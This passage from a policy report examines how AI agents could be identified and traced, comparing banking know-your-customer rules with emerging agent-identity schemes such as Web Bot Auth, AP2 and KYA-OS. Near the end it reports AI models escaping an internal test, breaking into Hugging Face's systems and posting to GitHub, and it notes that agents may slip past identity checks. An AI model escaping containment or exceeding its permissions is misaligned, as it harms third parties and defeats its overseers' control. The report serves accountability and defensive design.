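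A dishonest importer might instead use the sub-agents to split one large payment into 100 small ones. US cash-reporting rules address this trick by requiring a bank to add together cash transactions in a day if it knows they are for the same person. Links between parent and child IDs would let a service do the same for sub-agents, even if they used different accounts.

### Who could act as the gatekeeper

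KYC depends on businesses that customers cannot easily avoid. A person who dislikes one bank's questions can go to another, but the next bank must ask them too. Banks also face large penalties for neglecting their duties, though the neglect can last for years before it is punished. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to prosecutors, it had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years.

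The rules on customer checks and records still have gaps. Investment advisers will not have to run anti-money-laundering programs until January 2028, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes 2028 Compliance Date for Adviser AML Programs* (2026). FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) would extend customer checks to companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. But FinCEN has dropped a 2020 proposal on crypto wallets that people hold themselves, according to Pape's *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware* (2026). Regulators find it easier to impose duties on a company than to reach people who transact without an intermediary.

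Deployers are the obvious gatekeepers for agents because they can see everything their agents do and can shut them down. But users can easily switch deployers, so a fraudster would choose one that did not check its users unless the law required all of them to. A US bank also could not simply accept a deployer's check in place of its own. It may rely on another institution only if that institution is subject to anti-money-laundering rules, has a federal financial regulator, and certifies its anti-money-laundering program every year.

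Service providers are in a stronger position when they control something the user needs. Chan and colleagues suggest that a financial institution could restrict agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer. An agent might evade the restriction by using the bank's website as a person would. The bank would then not know that an agent was involved, but it would still know which verified customer's account was being used. A site that lets anyone join under any name has no verified customer records to fall back on, so an agent like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh is hardest to trace on such sites.

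Compute providers, which rent out the computers that AI systems run on, are a third possibility. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed KYC for them in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The US government would set a threshold of computing power, and providers would verify customers above it, keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, since a provider can limit how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

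The US government took up part of the idea in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained certain large AI models. The department had not made the rule final when the administration changed a year later, and President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The proposal also rested on a separate order about cloud customers' identity, which Trump had signed in January 2021.

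Even a complete scheme of this kind would miss most agents. Egan and Heim were concerned with training the most advanced models, which takes enormous computing power, but a harmful agent may need only one rented server. Chan and colleagues think compute providers could help with large deployments of agents, perhaps by asking users to prove they have identifiers or logs in place. They also warn that a few companies dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society.

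### Agents that users run themselves

A user who downloads a model and runs it at home has no deployer and no compute provider. Other users may combine several deployers' systems into one agent, so that no deployer sees enough to be concerned. Chan and colleagues note that a malicious user might do this deliberately. In 2024 they expected deployers to cover much agent activity because the most capable models were available only through deployers. That argument is weaker now that Kimi K2.5, which can direct 100 sub-agents, is free to download, although most people would have to rent the hardware to run a model that large.

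If banks and shops required IDs, honest people who run their own agents could be locked out. Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free website certificates automatically. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a website's domain and does not ask who the applicant is. A similar service could give each agent a stable identifier, but somebody else would have to verify the user.

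They also suggest that courts consider visibility measures when deciding liability. A person whose agent caused harm might then face a lighter penalty if they had run it with an ID and proper logs. This would reward careful hobbyists without barring anyone from running an agent, but it would have little effect on someone who expects never to be found.

### Results and costs of the banking rules

Estimates suggest that authorities recover very little criminal money. Drawing on earlier estimates, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (2011), in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows*, put criminal proceeds at about 3.6% of world output (range 2.3% to 5.5%), or $2.1 trillion in 2009. It estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money flowing through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Europol (2016), in *Does Crime Still Pay?*, compared seizures that EU countries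 reported for 2010 to 2014 with an estimate of criminal profits, and found that authorities froze 2.2% of those profits and finally confiscated 1.1%.

In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), the policy researcher Ronald Pol concluded that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times what authorities recover. Both ratios are rough, because the amount of criminal money is a guess and estimates of compliance spending rely heavily on industry surveys. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, put worldwide spending at $206 billion in 2023. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 11 US banks' costs for 2018 and found much smaller burdens, about 2% of operating expenses for the smallest banks and under 1% for the largest.

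Better data would probably still show a low recovery rate, since even ten times Pol's figure would be only 1%. The stronger reply is that recovered money is the wrong measure, because the rules may deter some crimes and bank records help to solve others in which nobody recovers any money. In the same 2020 study, GAO estimated from a survey of six federal law enforcement agencies that 72% of their investigators, analysts and prosecutors had used Bank Secrecy Act reports between 2015 and 2018. The survey does not show how many cases would have failed without the reports. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018 that nobody could evaluate the system properly without better data, which is a reason to doubt confident verdicts on either side.

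Agent IDs are mainly meant to help investigators explain a suspicious act they already know about, so the usefulness of the records matters more than the recovery rate. The results of bank monitoring are more discouraging. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, 19 large banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so about 96% of the alerts led to no report. As far as the banks knew, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports.

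When fraud is rare, it is hard to avoid producing far more false alerts than correct ones. If agents make 10 million payments a day and one in 10,000 is fraudulent, there are 1,000 frauds a day. A monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments will produce 900 correct alerts and nearly 100,000 false ones. A deployer could ask users to confirm flagged payments, but people who see a hundred false warnings for every real one will soon approve them without looking.

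Hadfield and colleagues consider whether wider KYC requirements across the economy could stop rogue agents from accumulating money, but judge that these would be "onerous and hard to implement effectively or uniformly". They also fear that tight limits on ordinary payments would push agents towards cryptocurrencies, where nobody checks identity or can reverse a transaction. They would rather start with AI companies training their agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to use it. This could restrain an agent that goes astray on its own, but it would not prevent a criminal from telling an agent to use cryptocurrency.

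### People who cannot pass the checks

Identity checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. In the World Bank's 2017 Global Findex survey, about a fifth of adults without an account at a financial institution said they lacked the necessary documents. Others lose accounts because they look risky or cost too much to check. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2018 that about 80% of banks near the US border with Mexico had recently closed accounts over money-laundering risks.

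The details of a rule can determine who qualifies. Gayed reports that under FinCEN's November 2026 proposal, a US person who owns part of a company would have to give a Social Security number. They could no longer use an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number, which the tax authority issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number.

If agents needed a verified user, the same people could lose access to agents, and then to any service that had become hard to use without one. Chan and colleagues warn that services might also refuse people whose details merely correlate with fraud. Hadfield and colleagues point out that even people who don't use agents may have to prove that they are not agents themselves. Limiting identity checks to large payments and other high-stakes actions would reduce all of these harms, but in many smaller frauds the identifier would then lead only to an unverified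 account.

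## Agent identity schemes in industry and standards bodies

An agent often uses its user's log-in, so the service it visits records the agent's actions as the user's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) calls the result "a black hole for accountability". South edited the paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains log-in standards that many websites use. In comments to NIST, the US standards institute, the foundation described the paper, published on 7 October 2025, as "a call to action" (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

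Companies and standards groups have since drafted or built several schemes to distinguish an agent from its user. The schemes differ in what a service can learn from them.

| Scheme | What the agent presents | What it mainly identifies |
|---|---|---|
| "On-behalf-of" log-in | A token with two identities in it | The user, the agent and the access the user allowed |
| Web Bot Auth | A signature on its web requests | The company whose platform runs the agent |
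| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Signed records of the user's instructions | The user's permission |
| KYAPay | One token with identity and payment details | A verified identity and a means of payment |
| KYA-OS | Proof of who it is, who sent it and what it may do | The agent, the user and the user's permission |

### Log-ins that separate the agent from the user

OAuth is the standard that lets one app use an account in another without receiving the password. The user approves certain kinds of access, and a server issues the app a token to send with each request. For agents, South recommends an "on-behalf-of" token that contains separate entries for the user and the agent. A service that logs both can later distinguish the user's actions from the agent's.

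A published OAuth standard already includes the entry for the acting party. The extension for AI agents that South cites was only an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit and which expires after six months unless renewed.

A token is of little use for tracing if nobody checked who asked for it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular way to connect AI models to outside tools, has allowed any software to register itself with a tool's server and receive credentials immediately. South warns that this creates a large number of clients with no link to a developer or company. The server can distinguish the clients, but its operator has no one to contact about them.

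Tokens could have helped the importer whose sub-agent sent $9,000 to a thief. Her main agent could have given each sub-agent a narrower token, good for one supplier and no more than $5,000, and the bank would have refused the payment. The agent can get narrower tokens from a central server, which takes time but makes them easier to cancel. Newer formats let the agent add the restrictions without contacting anyone. But if the importer then withdraws her permission, she has no sure way to cancel the tokens her agent has already passed on. South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token, to reduce the damage if it is cancelled late.

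South also wants companies to be able to delete a compromised agent's identity from every system that recognises it. This would stop the agent from coming back, but investigators may need that identity months later. A company would therefore have to remove the agent's access but keep the record, as banks do after an account closes.

These methods work well inside one company, which can issue all the log-ins and set the rules, but less well when an agent moves between organisations. Companies including Microsoft and Okta sell identity systems for agents, but South found that such systems could work together only to a limited extent. An agent can also avoid tokens by clicking through a website as a person would.

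### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (an internet standards body), is meant for agents that browse ordinary websites. The platform that runs an agent signs the agent's web requests, and the website checks the signature. The check works whatever internet address the request comes from.

This is the same basic technique that Chan and co-authors proposed for agent IDs, but the signature belongs to the platform rather than to one instance. A shop can learn which company's platform sent a request, but not which customer sent the agent or what the customer allowed. Like the car dealers' general mark of 1903, the signature identifies a business that can look up the rest in its own records.

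The underlying signature standard lets the signer choose which parts of a request to sign. A merchant that wanted to rely on the signature in a dispute would need the platform to sign the order itself, not only the website's address and the time.

South reported in 2025 that the proposal was "gaining significant traction" through a collaboration between Browserbase, which supplies browsers for agents, and the web companies Cloudflare and Vercel. Cloudflare's support matters because many websites use its software to block bots. The collaboration is evidence of interest among suppliers, but South gives no figures for how many sites check the signatures or how much agent traffic carries them.

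Wide adoption could create what South calls a "two-tiered web", where websites admit agents from known platforms and restrict the rest. People who run their own agents would then need a key that websites recognise. They would face the same problem if banks and shops required agents to have IDs.

### Payment mandates and identity tokens

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what the user agreed to. A user might tell an agent to buy two concert tickets for no more than $200 when they go on sale, and sign this instruction as an "Intent Mandate". When the agent finds tickets, the user approves the exact purchase by signing a "Cart Mandate". If the user authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself, but only if the tickets meet every condition in the Intent Mandate.

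If the buyer later denies ordering the tickets, the merchant can produce both mandates. They are weaker evidence when someone has deceived the agent. A fraudulent site that tricks the agent into buying worthless tickets for $190 could obtain two valid mandates, because the purchase was within the user's limits. An investigator would still need the activity log to find out why the agent chose that site.

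KYAPay deals with an agent that visits a service where its user has no account. Its "Know Your Agent" process extends firms' identity checks on people and businesses to the agent. The process produces a signed token that combines verified identity details with payment information, so the agent can sign up and pay in one step. Of the schemes in the table, KYAPay is the closest to a bank's customer check, and it has the same weakness in that the merchant has to trust whoever did the checking.

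A US bank would usually still have to make its own check. Gong (2026) writes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a software agent in traditional finance "cannot simply appear as a counterparty" and must go through account opening, customer checks and decisions about who is liable. Gong expects agents to start trading with one another in decentralised finance, where software can already control a cryptocurrency wallet without opening an account. Know Your Agent checks would be easiest to avoid there.

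### One purchase through KYA-OS

KYA-OS, short for Know Your Agent Operating System, combines proof of identity with proof of permission. The identity verification company Vouched developed it as MCP-I and donated it in March 2026 to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry group that develops open identity standards. *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, by Vouched employees Keisner and Hobbs, explains the design.

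Suppose a woman wants her agent to buy a coat from an online shop she has never used. She already holds a "verifiable credential", a signed digital statement of who she is. She issues a second credential that authorises the agent to buy one coat from this shop for up to $150.

The agent has a "decentralised identifier", a string that others can use to look up the agent's public key and check that the agent is the one it claims to be. When it places the order, it presents this identifier along with both credentials. The request goes first to a verifier, which is often software in front of the shop's website. The verifier checks that the agent controls its identifier, that both credentials are genuine and that the order falls within the woman's permission. If the coat now costs $180, the verifier should reject the order. If the order passes these checks, the verifier sends it to the shop, which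 can also ask for the identity details.

The shop then runs its own fraud checks, which Keisner and Hobbs say it still needs. A thief who got an identity credential in someone else's name could give an agent valid permission to shop.

Keisner and Hobbs compare the arrangement to a power of attorney. A title company that has never met a buyer's attorney can rely on a notarised document that identifies the buyer and the attorney and sets out what the attorney may do. Unlike a license plate or a bank's customer check, such a document provides evidence of what the agent had authority to do.

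How much a shop checks depends on which of KYA-OS's three levels it adopts. At Level 1, it can keep using existing log-in identifiers. Level 2 requires the full check of the agent's identifier and permission at the time of each request, and lets users cancel a permission. Level 3 adds records that nobody can alter. A shop at Level 1 could therefore check much less than the one in the example.

Keisner and Hobbs also describe the agent's identifier as stable, whereas Chan and colleagues would give every instance its own identifier. If ten copies of an agent shared one stable identifier, the shop would know whose agent had bought the coat but not which copy had bought it.

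There is little evidence of use so far. Keisner and Hobbs mention one online merchant that has let agents make purchases with tools based on the framework, but do not say how many purchases were made. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* reports new members and interest from organisations in China and Korea. It also says Vouched verifies millions of identities a month, but Vouched checks people as well as agents, so the figure does not show how many agents use KYA-OS.

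### NIST's work and its current status

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to The National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Earlier that month, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) had asked for comments on a possible project to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes the project, which would link agents to particular users, record each agent's actions under its own identity and track where its instructions and data came from.

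Booth and colleagues left open whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware. They also limited the first phase to agents inside companies, where the company controls both the agent and the systems it uses. They left "external agents from untrusted sources" for later, although those are the agents that a victim of fraud or hacking most needs to trace.

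The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a talk scheduled for 10 November. NIST has since published a summary of the comments, but the project has not started. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still describes it as a "potential" project that needs a draft description. (NIST now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in the project's name.) The planned result is a voluntary practice guide for companies, with worked examples.

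NIST has begun a series of blog posts on agent identity. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth and three colleagues (2026), appeared in October. The first, *Back to the Future*, argues that agents need their own identifiers, bound to the identity of whoever operates them. It acknowledges that this is harder with consumers' agents, because a business has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, which promotes alternatives to passwords, is looking at ways to bind an agent's credentials to its user, but that work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with their agents unless the secure method is also easy.

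Financial firms also need to keep track of what each of their own agents can do. In the working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a profile for each agent that a firm deploys. The profile would record the model and its version, the agent's tools and credentials, where it runs and who is accountable for it. A firm could start with its own description of the agent, then test that description, and finally have an independent assessor repeat the tests. A new model or tool could invalidate the profile.

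This is close to what Chan and co-authors call certification. It would help a bank or its regulator more than a stranger, who would see no identifier on the agent's actions. It also has to work at scale, since BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one internal platform. Hsu and colleagues would give such a platform its own profile, setting limits for every agent on it. If one agent got past those limits, all the profiles that relied on the platform would become invalid.

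### Where the schemes came from

The OpenID Foundation's paper has the clearest link to Chan and co-authors. In it, South cites *IDs for AI Systems* for the point that identifying an agent means knowing which instance acted and what properties its system has. South also cites a 2025 paper on delegating authority to agents that Chan co-wrote with South and others. Chan also contributed to the Singapore Consensus by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), which includes a principle of traceable identity.

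KYA-OS seems to have arisen separately. Keisner and Hobbs say that Vouched started in human identity verification, noticed that MCP had no way to establish who an agent was acting for, and then looked for existing technology that could do this. They do not mention Chan's papers. Neither do Booth and colleagues, whose proposal builds on the standards that companies already use to manage log-ins and access.

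These origins help explain what the schemes do well. A merchant wants to know whether it will be paid and whether the customer can later deny the order, and an employer wants to control which files an agent can open. In both cases the agent asks for something, so the merchant or employer can demand credentials first. Chan and co-authors were also concerned with people harmed by an agent they never agreed to deal with.

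### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack after escaping from an internal test, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had learned this only that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026).

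Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and no identifier in the traffic led it to OpenAI. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, explain that OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity in its test, and that the source became clear only when the two companies' investigations connected. An identifier would mainly have let Hugging Face contact OpenAI sooner, so that OpenAI could shut down the agent and preserve its records.

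Web Bot Auth identifies the right party for this case, because Hugging Face needed the name of a company, not a user. Web Bot Auth would have helped if OpenAI had signed all the traffic leaving its test systems. But a company has little reason to set up signing for a system that is not supposed to reach the internet, and an agent that escapes its intended environment may also bypass the software that adds the signatures. The instance IDs that Chan and co-authors propose have the same limitation, because the deployer has to attach them.

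OpenAI had disclosed a day earlier that another unreleased model had also escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). These escapes give AI companies a reason to label traffic at the edge of their test networks, where an agent would find it harder to avoid or remove the label. But an agent that found an unmonitored way out would still be anonymous.

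AP2, KYAPay and KYA-OS would have done little to identify the intruder, because there was no purchase and no customer had given the agent permission to enter Hugging Face's systems. A service can turn away agents that lack credentials where it checks for them, but an intruder looks for a way around those checks. NIST's planned project might have helped OpenAI work out which of its systems was responsible. It would not have helped Hugging Face, because its first phase leaves out external agents, and the intruder was external to Hugging Face.

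Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace agents without registering them in advance. An authorised investigator would ask AI companies to search their logs, over a short period, for distinctive material that the agent had read. A match would identify the account behind the agent. The method works only if the companies keep logs and cooperate, and it does not cover agents whose operators run the models on their own machines.
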